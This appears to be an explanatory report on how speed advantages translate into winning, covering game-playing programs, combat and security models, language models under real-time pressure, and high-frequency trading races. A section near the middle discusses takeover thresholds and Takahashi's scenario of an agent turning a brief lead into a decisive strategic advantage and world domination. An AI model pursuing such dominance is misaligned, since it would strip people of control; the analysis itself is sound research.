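An agent can also use its speed before a game begins. Andy Jones studied this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) using Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex can't end in a draw, and changing the board size changes the game's difficulty. Jones trained many AlphaZero-style programs, which learn by playing against themselves, and varied the computing power used for training and for search during play.

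With ten times as much training, a program could play equally well using roughly a tenth of the search during a game. The computing power needed for training grew exponentially with both the desired rating and the size of the board. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well.

Jones compares the contest to a lottery in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the computing power wins two games out of three. The odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' computing power, as they do when each doubling of computing power adds 120 points.

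*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) repeated this kind of analysis for Connect Four and Pentago, modeling a program's odds of winning as a power of its training compute. The exponent for Jones's small Hex boards is roughly 1.3, so a program with ten times its opponent's training compute would have odds of about 20 to 1. The exponents for the other two games were much smaller. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) used Jones's data to examine how a single trained network's rating against perfect play changed with the amount it searched during play. A curve fitted to part of the results accurately predicted the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, discusses the same question for language models, whose developers must divide a budget between training a better model and letting it work longer on each answer.

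Search and training are not perfect substitutes, however. Braun trained a smaller network to imitate a larger one. With 25 searches each, the smaller network was 176 points weaker. Allowing it 58 searches, because each took less computation, shrank the gap to 38 points. But with 250 searches each, the gap was 258 points, because the larger network's better judgement made its search more productive. Braun warns that the exact gaps may not apply to the final program. Still, they suggest that a slow agent with better judgement can benefit more from each extra second than a fast agent with worse judgement.

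### When the problem is other people

In some games, the best move depends mostly on what other players will do. Gill and Prowse (2017), in *Using Response Times to Measure Strategic Complexity*, studied 780 students in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, every student chose a whole number from 0 to 100 within 90 seconds. The student closest to 70% of the group's average won six dollars.

If all three players reason perfectly and expect the others to do so, they all choose 0. But this choice can lose against ordinary people. If the other two choose 20 and 30, the average is about 16.7 and the target is about 11.7, so the player who chose 20 wins, no matter how quickly the third player worked out 0.

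Students who thought a minute longer on average won about 7 percentage points more of their rounds. But when a student thought a minute longer than usual in a similar situation, their chance of winning was 6 percentage points lower and their earnings were about 14% lower. In these rounds, students were more likely to raise their number and less likely to choose 0.

Gill and Prowse conclude that "overthinking" hurts performance. But the students chose how long to think, so confusion could also explain why some both took longer and played worse. The experiment shows that spending more time on a decision need not improve it, particularly when the missing information is what other people are thinking. This agrees with Hutter's suspicion that an agent can extract only a limited amount from fixed information. The experiment doesn't show that a faster mind would do badly at this game.

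People can also use limited time well by thinking mainly when it matters. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) found in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* that players tend to think longer when they have more to gain from it. A slower player who does this is at less of a disadvantage than the speed ratio suggests.

### How quickly machines overtook people

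*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) tracks chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They improved by an average of 37.6 rating points a year, from novice level to a rating of 3,547. Human champions improved much more slowly. If a champion's strength stayed fixed, a program improving at this rate would need about 20 years to go from scoring 10% against the champion to 90%.

The actual progress took about as long. The best programs reached strong-amateur level in the late 1970s, and IBM's Deep Blue, a specialized supercomputer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By 2006, a program on a desktop computer could beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Stockfish's developers say their program is now stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware.

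Much of the gain came from speed. The computing power used by chess programs grew about a hundred-million-fold over the period, and each tenfold increase was associated with 242 more points. Differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in ratings. Programming methods also improved during those decades, so these figures probably include some of their effect. The Deep Blue team estimated that a tenfold speedup alone added 200 points. At that rate, hardware would explain about 1,600 of the roughly 2,300 points gained, or 70%. This estimate is rough because the number of points a speedup adds depends on how strong the program already is.

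Better methods have recently been improving chess programs faster than the historical growth in their computing power, which was 38% a year. In ten-second games, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time to match Stockfish 17, which came out a little over three years later. In one-minute games it needs 16 times as much. These improvements are equivalent to speedups of about 75% and 140% a year. One large jump came in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. On the Computer Chess Index (2026), that version gained 168 points at the shortest time setting and 90 at the longest. More recently, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18, which came out only in January 2026.

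*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts such rating gains into equivalent speedups, using a rate of about 99 points per doubling of speed. At that rate, a 44-point gain has the same effect as using a 36% faster computer. When a doubling is worth fewer points, the same gain equals a larger speedup.

Programs took four or five years to go from strong amateur to champion in Go, compared with about 20 years in chess. Go programs had reached strong-amateur level by about 2012, and in 2013 Crazy Stone still needed a four-stone handicap to beat the professional Yoshio Ishida. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one, and the following year it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

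Faster hardware alone can't explain the jump. At 47 points per doubling, even a thousandfold speedup would add only about 470 points. AlphaGo's main advance was combining search with neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself. That training also took a great deal of computing power before play began. In 2017, DeepMind matched a newer version, AlphaGo Zero, against the one that had beaten Lee. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games, running on four of Google's AI chips while the older version ran on 48.

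## How quickly does the faster player win when the game does not wait?

In chess, extra speed only allows deeper thought. In a battle or a video game, the situation changes while a player thinks, so a faster player can also respond sooner and act more often. These advantages can matter much more than the extra thought. How soon they lead to a takeover depends mainly on whether the slower player's losses accumulate.

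### A resource that changes hands

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models computer break-ins that nobody notices as a game in which two players compete for one resource, such as an email account. Either player can seize it at any moment by paying a fixed cost, and keeps it until the other player moves. Neither sees the other's moves. The attacker moves by stealing the password, and the defender moves by resetting it.

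Suppose the defender resets the password once a day and the attacker steals it once every ten days, with each starting at a random moment. On average, a theft happens halfway between two resets, so the attacker keeps the account for half a day out of every ten, or 5% of the time. In general, if the faster player moves s times as often as the slower one, the slower player holds the resource for 1/(2s) of the time. The faster player holds it 75% of the time with a twofold speed advantage, 90% with a fivefold one and 95% with a tenfold one.

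These shares don't change over time, because holding the resource gives a player no lasting advantage. Measured by the 90% threshold, a player with s = 5 takes over almost from the start, while a player with s = 4 never does.

The faster player can win complete control when moves are costly. In the example, each theft gives the attacker half a day of control on average. If a theft costs more than that control is worth, the attacker does best to give up. Stealing passwords more often wouldn't help, because the attacker would lose money on every theft. More generally, if a move costs the slower player as much as k hours of control are worth, that player should give up when the faster player moves more than once every 2k hours. This threshold doesn't depend on the speed ratio.

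If both players can choose how often to move, their costs determine their speeds. At equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its pace, a player whose moves cost a tenth as much moves ten times as often and holds the resource 95% of the time. After paying for its moves, it keeps 90% of the resource's value. Its rival spends everything it gains on moves. If the players have equal costs, each holds the resource half the time and also spends all its gains on moves.

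A player can do even better by announcing a pace slightly faster than the one at which its rival gives up, and sticking to it. The rival then stays out. With the tenfold cost advantage, the player would hold the resource all the time and spend only 5% of the resource's value on moves. Even a player whose moves cost 1.8 times as much as its rival's can profit slightly from this strategy.

The formula 1/(2s) also applies only when the slower player does not know when the faster one moves. An attacker that learns when the resets happen can steal the password just after one and keep the account for a full day. With s = 10, this doubles its share to 10%. If it could also move as often as the defender, it would hold the account almost permanently. The defender can make the information useless by resetting the password at random times, but some gaps between resets are then long, and a theft is more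 likely to fall in a long gap. The attacker's share is therefore still about 10%, even if it knows nothing about the timing.

### Losses that add up

In a battle, a player's losses also weaken it for the rest of the contest. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described this with a pair of equations during the First World War. In his model of aimed fire, every soldier puts enemies out of action at a constant rate:

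fast side's losses per hour = slow side's rate of fire × slow side's numbers

slow side's losses per hour = fast side's rate of fire × fast side's numbers

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) defines a side's fighting strength as its rate of fire multiplied by the square of its numbers. The model's equations imply Lanchester's square law, which states that the difference between the two sides' strengths stays constant throughout the battle, so the side that starts out stronger wins.

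The law squares the number of soldiers but not their rate of fire, so a proportional increase in speed helps less than the same increase in numbers. A side that fires ten times as fast can match an enemy only √10, or about 3.2, times its size. A hundred of these fast soldiers would beat 300 slow ones, with 32 of the hundred surviving, but would lose to 400.

With equal numbers, however, the faster side wins quickly and loses few soldiers. Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight on each side, a slow soldier takes an hour on average to put one enemy out of action, and a fast soldier is s times as fast. The battle lasts artanh(1/√s)/√s hours, or about 1/s hours when s is large.

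| Speed ratio | Length of battle | Faster side's losses, of 1,000 | Numbers that speed can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 107 minutes | 698 | 1.05 to 1 |
| 2 | 37 minutes | 293 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 51 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 100 | 36 seconds | 5 | 10 to 1 |

Even a 10% faster rate of fire leads to total victory, though with heavy losses. In FlipIt, the same advantage would give the faster player only 55% of the resource. Combat is more decisive because a soldier who is out of action also stops shooting, so an early lead reduces all later losses. One side always wins unless the two strengths are exactly equal. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) gives the solution for equal strengths, where both forces shrink exponentially towards zero.

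Speed offsets a larger disadvantage in numbers when neither side can aim. If soldiers fire at random into an area, their hits also depend on how many targets the area contains. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) gives equations for both this case and aimed fire. The equations for unaimed fire lead to a linear law, under which a tenfold rate of fire offsets a tenfold disadvantage in numbers. The ratio between the surviving forces then grows exponentially, as in the growth models with a returns exponent of 1. If both battles start with the same rate of losses, a side with s = 10 makes up 90% of the survivors after about 15 minutes of unaimed fire, but less than six minutes of aimed fire.

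Real battles often mix the two, and some analysts raise the size of each force to the power of 1.5 as a compromise. A tenfold rate of fire would then make up for being outnumbered about 4.6 to one.

Under the square law, a fast agent is also much more dangerous to rivals it can face one at a time, so slower players should act together. MacKay advises a side that relies on numbers to bring all its units into the fight as quickly as possible. The hundred fast soldiers who would lose to 400 slow ones at once could defeat 900 if they fought them in nine separate groups of 100.

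### Slowing one player down

In both models, the players act at different rates but do not think. A 2024 experiment slowed down a player that also had to think. GPT-3.5, a language model that is very weak by current standards, played StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight in real time. Software described the game to the model in text, and the model replied with an assessment and about ten orders for the game to carry out. A reply took 6.2 seconds on average. The experimenter then added delays and ran ten games at each delay against the easiest built-in opponent.

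| Slowdown | Added delay per reply | Games won, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 seconds | 10 |
| 100% | 6 seconds | 10 |
| 200% | 12 seconds | 9 |
| 300% | 18 seconds | 7 |
| 400% | 25 seconds | 2 |
| 500% | 31 seconds | 0 |

A 500% slowdown makes a player six times as slow. In chess, at 50 to 70 Elo points per doubling, this would lower a player's rating by 130 to 180 points. In StarCraft, a player that had won every game lost every game once it was slowed down. Luck can matter a lot in ten games, but even if the true win rates were 74% and 26%, the drop would be more than 350 points.

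The drop was also abrupt. The game kept working through the model's list of orders during a delay, so the model could tolerate a moderate slowdown. With longer delays, it could no longer replace its losses during an attack. In one game, it had more than 12,000 unspent minerals (the game's main resource) and correctly called for more buildings and soldiers, but it still lost. The model also gave fewer orders per minute when its replies were slower, so the experiment can't separate the effects of late reactions and fewer actions.

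A commenter on the experiment objected that the model had never learned to play slowly, so it probably looked weaker than a slow player has to be. A fast player can control every soldier individually, while a slow one should build automatic defences and concentrate on its economy and long-term strategy. The experimenter replied that a model with better reasoning might infer on its own that it was too slow and change its strategy.

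Later evidence supports the objection. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model to play Snake and Frogger. To measure time independently of hardware, they advanced the game one step each time the model had written a set number of tokens. When they cut the time per step from 400 tokens to 50, a model trained only on paused games lost at least 97% of its reward, while one trained under gradually increasing time pressure lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on new ones.

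In a new version of Frogger with 50 tokens per step, the model trained on paused games lost every game because it was still thinking when a car hit the frog. The one trained under time pressure won 69% of its games, down from 95% with 400 tokens per step. Slowness still hurt it, but far less than the StarCraft experiment would suggest. The experiments used simple games and one small model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

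### Where more speed stops paying

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite change by making language models faster. They stored the numbers inside each model less precisely, which speeds up the calculations but can make the answers worse. The models then played the fighting game Street Fighter and traded in a simulated stock market.

Storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 barely affects its answers, so comparing these two versions comes closest to isolating the effect of speed. In Street Fighter, the change cut one model's latency from 349 to 222 milliseconds, making it about 1.6 times as fast. The faster version won 72.5% of its matches against the slower one. That is an advantage of about 260 Elo points per doubling of speed, roughly four times the usual figure for chess. Because there were only 40 matches, the true value could be below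 100, but that would still be more than in chess.

The trading simulation used second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from one day in August 2024. When the gap between buying and selling prices exceeded 2%, the competing models began deciding whether to trade. The simulation ranked them by response time and gave the faster ones better prices. Reducing a larger model's numerical precision from 16 to 8 bits cut its latency from 1,302 to 801 milliseconds and raised its return for the day from 17% to 23%.

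Kang and colleagues then went further and reduced part of each model to 4 bits, which saves more time but does more damage.

| Share of layers at 4 bits | Street Fighter latency | Matches won against the 16-bit version | Trading latency | Return in one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 222 ms | 72.5% | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 20% | 207 ms | 77.5% | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| 30% | 200 ms | 80% | – | – |
| 40% | 192 ms | 62.5% | 623 ms | 12.9% |
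| 60% | 178 ms | 12.5% | 558 ms | 0% |
| 80% | 153 ms | 0% | 503 ms | 0% |

In Street Fighter, results peaked at a reply time of 200 milliseconds. A character needs about that long to complete an action, so faster replies brought no further benefit, while the model's decisions kept getting worse. In the trading simulation, the model's decisions became too poor before extra speed stopped being useful. Its return peaked at a reply time of 713 milliseconds and fell to zero by 558.

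Speed can even hurt an agent with poor judgement. A smaller trading model lost 3% in a day when its latency was 619 milliseconds and 13% when its latency was 394 milliseconds. The returns mean little, because they cover a single day and Kang and colleagues built the reward for speed into the simulation. But the results do show that acting faster helps an agent only if its decisions are good.

### Current models against the clock

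Several later experiments tested how language models balance longer thinking against the delay it causes. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), Wen, Ye and colleagues compared two kinds of agent in three simple games, scored from 0 to 1. Agents that planned at length scored 0.92 when they had time to generate 32,000 tokens per step of the game, but only 0.05 when they had time for 4,000. Agents that answered quickly coped with the time pressure, but their score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

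Wen and colleagues also combined the two. One model planned without interruption while another read the first model's unfinished reasoning and chose a move in time for each step. The pair still scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and 0.50 in the hardest games. However, the same arrangement did much worse than a single model trained under time pressure when Schneider and colleagues tried it in their own games.

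Much stronger models have the same problem. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per reply, with Jev, a model that only chooses among given options and was about 36 times as fast, taking about half a second. When six video games paused for each reply, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of them. When the games kept running, Jev's speed more than made up for its weaker judgement, and it averaged 13.5 points out of 100 while GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5.

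Among models that answered within a second, though, the highest average score, 16.6, came from one that took 0.82 seconds. A smaller model from the same family answered in 0.28 seconds and scored 12.2. Once a model is fast enough to keep up with a game, better judgement seems to help more than further speed.

The slow model was most useful between games, when it studied Jev's defeats, tried alternatives in paused games and wrote short instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with no help from the slow model during play. The same instructions raised the average scores of three other models. A slow model and a fast one can therefore achieve more together than either does alone, provided the fast one doesn't have to wait.

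*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 tasks, including games and timed purchases on websites. None completed more than 44% of the tasks in real time. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% when the clock paused during its replies but 14% when it kept running. When the clock paused, more reasoning helped all six models tested for this, but when it kept running, more reasoning sometimes hurt. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 42% to 58% when the clock paused but fell from 16% to 8% when it kept running.

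Tang and colleagues attributed 41% of the failures in real time to thinking too long, missing a change or misjudging when to act. Most of the rest had other causes, such as errors in using the website or game.

People completed 72% of the games, compared with 32% for the best model. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, which required reading detailed instructions, the best model completed 52% and people completed 7%. So a model can be much faster than a person at reading and writing but several times slower at playing a video game.

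### Is a slight edge enough?

Takahashi (2023) argues in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* that when agents have similar physical resources and incomplete information about one another, predicting slightly better and responding slightly faster doesn't immediately give an agent an advantage in its behaviour. To dominate the others, an agent has to predict their actions further ahead than the time they need to react and the time signals need to travel. Otherwise, a rival can respond in a way the agent didn't foresee.

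As in chess, looking further ahead usually requires much more computation. Suppose each extra second of foresight takes ten times as much computation. An agent twice as fast as its rivals would then see only 0.3 seconds further ahead, an agent ten times as fast would see one second further, and an agent a thousand times as fast would see three seconds further. Takahashi concludes that an agent needs an overwhelming advantage in computing power to be sure of staying ahead.

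Adding computers doesn't fully solve this problem, because signals take time to travel between distant machines. An agent can run copies of itself in different places to respond locally, but the copies may then act on different information. Takahashi therefore expects a limit to how much computing power an agent can use within a given response time.

This argument is less convincing for contests that depend on acting first. In Street Fighter, a speed ratio of 1.6 was enough to win almost three-quarters of matches, and in Lanchester's model any advantage between otherwise equal forces eventually brings complete victory. A small speed advantage matters immediately if each quick action gains something the rival can't take back, but it matters much less if the agent has to predict the rival's actions.

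Takahashi also describes how a small advantage could become permanent, even though the paper assumes that technology spreads and rivals normally catch up. An agent might by chance gain enough resources for a brief, almost decisive lead. It could then use that time to reach what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Takahashi defines the term more narrowly, as having an effective answer to every move that opponents could make. The agent would have to reach that point before its rivals caught up, and Takahashi doesn't estimate how long either would take.

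## What does the fastest trader gain in a financial market?

If several traders in a financial market want the same shares at the same price, the exchange sells them to the trader whose order it processes first, even if the next order arrives only a millionth of a second later. Trading firms have competed over such small differences in latency for two decades.

For each company's shares, an exchange keeps an order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the highest offer to buy is £9.99 and the lowest offer to sell is £10.01. These offers are the best quotes, and the 2-pence gap between them is the spread. An investor who wants to buy a share immediately has to pay £10.01. If the share is worth £10.00, whoever posted that quote earns a penny. Firms that post quotes to earn the spread are called market makers. They supply liquidity, meaning they let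 others trade immediately, and anyone who accepts a quote takes liquidity.

A quote becomes stale when news changes the share's value before the market maker can cancel the quote. If good news raises the value to £10.10, anyone who buys at the quoted price of £10.01 gains 9 pence. Fast traders rush to buy, which is called sniping, while the market maker rushes to cancel. The exchange processes their messages one at a time, so only the first succeeds.

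### A race for stale quotes

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) models a market in which speed is profitable even though everyone sees the news at the same moment and nobody has private information.

Suppose five equally fast firms trade one company's shares. One posts quotes and the other four wait to snipe. Every hour, 90 investors each buy or sell 1,000 shares, and ten pieces of news each move the share's value up or down by 10 pence. After each piece of news, all five firms send a message, and each has a one-in-five chance of being first.

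The market maker earns half the spread from every investor but loses four races out of five. Each sniper wins one race in five. Since firms can choose either role, both must be equally profitable in equilibrium. The market maker's income from investors minus four-fifths of the sniping prize must therefore equal one-fifth of the prize, so the income must equal the whole prize:

investors per hour × half the spread = news per hour × (price move − half the spread)

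In the example, half the spread has to be 1 penny, because 90 × 1 = 10 × (10 − 1). Investors pay the market maker £900 an hour, and stale quotes are also worth £900 an hour. Each sniper wins £180 an hour from stale quotes on average. The market maker loses £720 an hour to the snipers and keeps £180 of what investors pay.

Fast connections and computers cost money, so firms join the race only until the prize no longer covers the cost:

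number of fast firms × cost of speed per firm = prize

If speed costs each firm £180 an hour, five firms enter and none makes a profit, while at £90 an hour, ten enter. Either way, they spend £900 an hour in total on speed, and investors pay for it through the spread. In this simple model, competition between market makers would reduce the spread to zero if there were no race.

If one of the five firms becomes a microsecond faster than the rest, it wins every race. Its share of wins rises from 20% to 100%, and its income rises from £180 to £900 an hour. Being ten times as fast would earn it nothing more, because only the order of arrival matters. In FlipIt, the game of stolen passwords, the faster player's share depended on the speed ratio.

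The prize doesn't grow with speed, because it depends on how often news arrives, how far prices move and how many shares are on offer. If the other four firms catch up, each firm again receives £180 but has to pay for the faster equipment. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Every firm would be better off if none invested in speed, but a firm that doesn't invest loses to those that do.

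Budish and colleagues found this pattern in real prices. They compared futures on the S&P 500 share index, which trade in Chicago, with a fund in New York that tracks the same index. When one price moved, traders could profit until the other caught up. From 2005 to 2011, the median length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median profit per unit traded hardly changed. Budish and colleagues estimated that exploiting the price gaps between this one pair was worth about $75 million a year.

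### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data show who won a race but not who lost, because an order that arrives too late is not recorded in the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this problem with data that a British regulator obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The data included every message to and from the exchange concerning 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in all. Among these messages were the exchange's replies to traders who had arrived too late.

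Aquilina and colleagues counted an event as a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel quotes for the same shares at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. This time window averaged about 200 microseconds.

For the 100 largest companies, they found an average of 537 races per company per day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have come so close together. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, less than the 29 microseconds the fastest traders needed to react to a message from the exchange. The races in one company's shares lasted less than a twentieth of a second per day in total but accounted for about a fifth of trading.

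The results depend heavily on how close together messages must be to count as a race.

| Time window | Races per day for a top-100 company | Share of all trading | Fall in investors' trading costs without races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 7% |
| Main estimate | 537 | 21% | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 42% |

The longer windows include races between firms with very different technology, but they may also include traders who were reacting to one another. "Trading costs" here means the spread that investors pay.

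Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for most of the losers, but no single firm dominated. The most successful firm won 21% of races and was the first loser in another 18%. Chance is part of the reason, since small random delays inside the exchange let the later message win about 4% of the time. So a firm that is only slightly faster on average doesn't win every race, although it would in the model.

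Fast firms win far more consistently against slow ones. In London, the top six firms took 80% of the shares traded in races, while slower participants had posted 58% of the quotes. According to a study cited in *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026), high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of trades at stale prices in dark pools, which are trading venues that don't display quotes. Measured by share of wins, fast traders as a group had taken over this kind of trade, but competition among them kept any single firm from doing so.

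An average race was worth only about £2, and more than a quarter of races had lost money ten seconds later. But race profits totalled 0.0042% of all trading, or 42 pence per £10,000 traded. That is about £60 million a year for British shares. If races are as common elsewhere as in London, the same rate applied to world share trading gives $4.8 billion for 2018, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. On the same assumption, the estimate for 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, is about $7 billion. These global estimates exclude currencies, bonds and futures.

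Newer data suggest similar races in American futures markets. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found that many orders at CME, a large futures exchange, arrived within microseconds of one another. Races are the leading explanation, but CME's public data leave out failed attempts, so the study couldn't count them.

### When a better strategy takes longer to compute

Speed also lets a trader act more often, which can make up for a simpler strategy. In *Fools Rush In*, Hanifan and Cartlidge (2019) tested this with five well-known trading algorithms in a simulated market. Each algorithm traded for customers who set a maximum buying price or a minimum selling price, and its profit was the difference between that limit and the price it obtained.

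Earlier simulations usually gave every algorithm one turn per round, however long it took to compute a price. Hanifan and Cartlidge measured the actual computation times over 52 million calls to the algorithms' code.

| Algorithm | How it sets its price | Computation time |
|---|---|---|
| Giveaway | offers the customer's limit | 4.2 microseconds |
| Shaver | improves on the best current quote by a penny | 6.9 microseconds |
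| Zero Intelligence Constrained | picks a random price that avoids a loss | 7.1 microseconds |
| Zero Intelligence Plus | adjusts its profit margin after trades and new quotes | 8.4 microseconds |
| Adaptive-Aggressive | estimates the price at which supply meets demand | 9.5 microseconds |

Adaptive-Aggressive had long been considered the best published strategy, and with equal turns it made more profit than each of the other four. Hanifan and Cartlidge then gave the algorithms turns in proportion to their measured speed. Shaver acted 1.38 times as often as Adaptive-Aggressive, which was enough for it to earn significantly more. Shaver also moved ahead of Zero Intelligence Plus, which had beaten it with equal turns, but that lead could have been due to chance. Most other pairings showed no clear difference, so speed changed the result mainly when the faster strategy also used current information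 from the order book.

Being faster sometimes reduced profits. In a version where speed affected only who acted first, Shaver earned more when it was slower than Giveaway, because Giveaway had by then posted its generous prices. Shaver did better when it was faster than the more careful Zero Intelligence Plus.

*Time Matters* (Hanifan, Watson and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study, also found that Shaver could beat Adaptive-Aggressive once the simulation accounted for reaction speed. In the same study, making Zero Intelligence Plus more eager to trade as a deadline approached significantly raised its profits.

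These simulated markets were much simpler than real ones. In *Fools Rush In*, no news changed the value of the asset, so we can learn little from the results about races for stale quotes. They do show that a modest speed ratio can reverse the ranking of two strategies, as it did when Kang and colleagues' language models traded in a simulated stock market.

### How far high-frequency firms took over

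People handled most trades in financial markets until the 1990s and early 2000s. By rough industry estimates, high-frequency trading firms, which use very fast computers to make large numbers of short-lived trades, accounted for about a fifth of US share trading in 2005 and about 60% in 2009. The ratio of their share to that of all other traders rose sixfold in those four years, from 0.25 to 1.5, which implies a growth advantage of about 45 percentage points a year. At that pace, their share would have passed 90% in 2013, but it had fallen to about half by 2012, and most later estimates are close to that level.

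Such estimates are uncertain because public data don't identify high-frequency firms and there are several ways to count their share. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) used Nasdaq records that do identify them, for 120 companies in 2009. On average, high-frequency firms accepted a quote in 33% of trading and had posted the accepted quote in 25%. Some trades had a high-frequency firm on both sides, so these firms took part in between 33% and 58% of trading. If each trade counts as one purchase and one sale, they made 29% of all purchases and sales.

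The choice of measure also affects where the curve can level off. Suppose a fast firm buys every share that an investor sells and resells it to another investor. The firm takes part in every trade, but it makes only half of all purchases and sales. Fast firms' share of purchases and sales can exceed 50% only if they trade with one another.

The levelling-off may also hide a change in what these firms do. Ibikunle and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the Nasdaq records to estimate high-frequency trading from public data, and applied it to 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023. They found that high-frequency firms took increasing amounts of liquidity in the years before 2020, while the amount they supplied grew little.

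High-frequency firms' profits fell much more than their market share. Industry estimates put their profits from US shares at about $5 billion in 2009 and little more than $1 billion in 2012. In the stale-quote model, profits shrink as rivals enter and spend more on speed. But markets also became calmer after the financial crisis, and in London, race profits were higher on days with more trading and larger price swings. Competition therefore probably explains only part of the decline.

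Individual firms still profited from being faster than their rivals. Aquilina and colleagues cite a study of Swedish data in which the relatively faster high-frequency firms earned significantly more than the others. Whether such profits lead to lasting dominance depends on what happens over many trades.

### Do fast traders make trading cheaper?

The main argument for fast traders is that many are market makers. A market maker that can update its quotes quickly loses less to snipers and can offer a narrower spread. It can also react sooner when prices on other exchanges change. Aldridge cites early studies in which algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and high-frequency firms helped prices reflect new information.

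Ibikunle and colleagues found that the effect of high-frequency firms on spreads depends on whether the firms supply liquidity or take it. Spreads were 28% lower where these firms supplied one standard deviation more liquidity than usual, and 38% higher where they took one standard deviation more. During the Covid-19 crisis, spreads widened sharply overall, but the link between fast market makers and lower spreads became stronger.

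The two activities were also associated in opposite ways with research by other investors. Before companies announced earnings, prices reflected 18% less of the coming news where fast firms took more liquidity, and 9% more where they supplied more of it. One likely reason is that investors have less incentive to study a company if trading on what they learn is expensive.

These are correlations, and fast market makers may prefer shares that are already cheap to trade. Ibikunle and colleagues tried to correct for this with a statistical method, but they warn against treating the figures as precise causal effects.

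Many firms both supply and take liquidity, which makes them hard to classify as helpful or harmful. In London, two of the top six firms supplied somewhat more liquidity in races than they took, while the other four took five times as much as they supplied.

Still, trading can get cheaper without a race over microseconds. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when the speed differences that mattered were much larger. Investors may have gained a lot from replacing people with computers and very little from making the computers a few microseconds faster.

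A faster exchange can also have mixed effects. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) describes a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange lets market makers update their quotes sooner, but also raises the chance that the next trader to reach them is a sniper rather than an ordinary investor. In that model, spreads widen only if news arrives often compared with investors.

### Slowing the race down

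Exchanges can reduce the value of speed by changing how they process orders, for example by adding a speed bump, a short delay on incoming messages. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2020) describes an asymmetric speed bump, which gives market makers a small head start by delaying orders that might hit stale quotes but not cancellations. If the delay is longer than a sniper's speed advantage, the market maker can cancel in time.

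The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds but updates the prices of some hidden orders without the delay. Those orders have usually moved to the new price before a sniper's order arrives to trade at the old price. The delay alone wouldn't change who wins a race between two traders, because it slows both equally. It is short for a person but at least 35 times as long as the most common winning margin in London.

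Ibikunle and colleagues' measures of high-frequency trading rose in 2011, when Nasdaq made its data feed faster, and fell at NYSE Amex in 2017, when that exchange introduced a speed bump. Firms therefore respond to changes in the value of speed, but these results don't show whether the speed bump made trading cheaper for investors.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change called frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A firm that received news 100 microseconds before its rivals would benefit only when the news arrived in the last 100 microseconds of a batch, or 0.1% of the time.

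Batch auctions also make snipers compete on price. Suppose a market maker is still offering shares at £10.01 after their value has risen to £10.10. In an ordinary market, the first sniper to arrive gets them for £10.01. In a batch auction, two snipers who want the shares have to bid against each other, which pushes the price towards £10.10. The market maker then loses little or nothing on the stale quote, so it can offer a narrower spread.

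The drawback is that no new price can form between auctions, so a long interval delays the market's response to news, while a short one leaves more room for sniping. Aldridge describes a model by Du and Zhu in which auctions should be about as frequent as the news if it comes on a schedule, but much more frequent if it comes unpredictably, so that traders can respond promptly.

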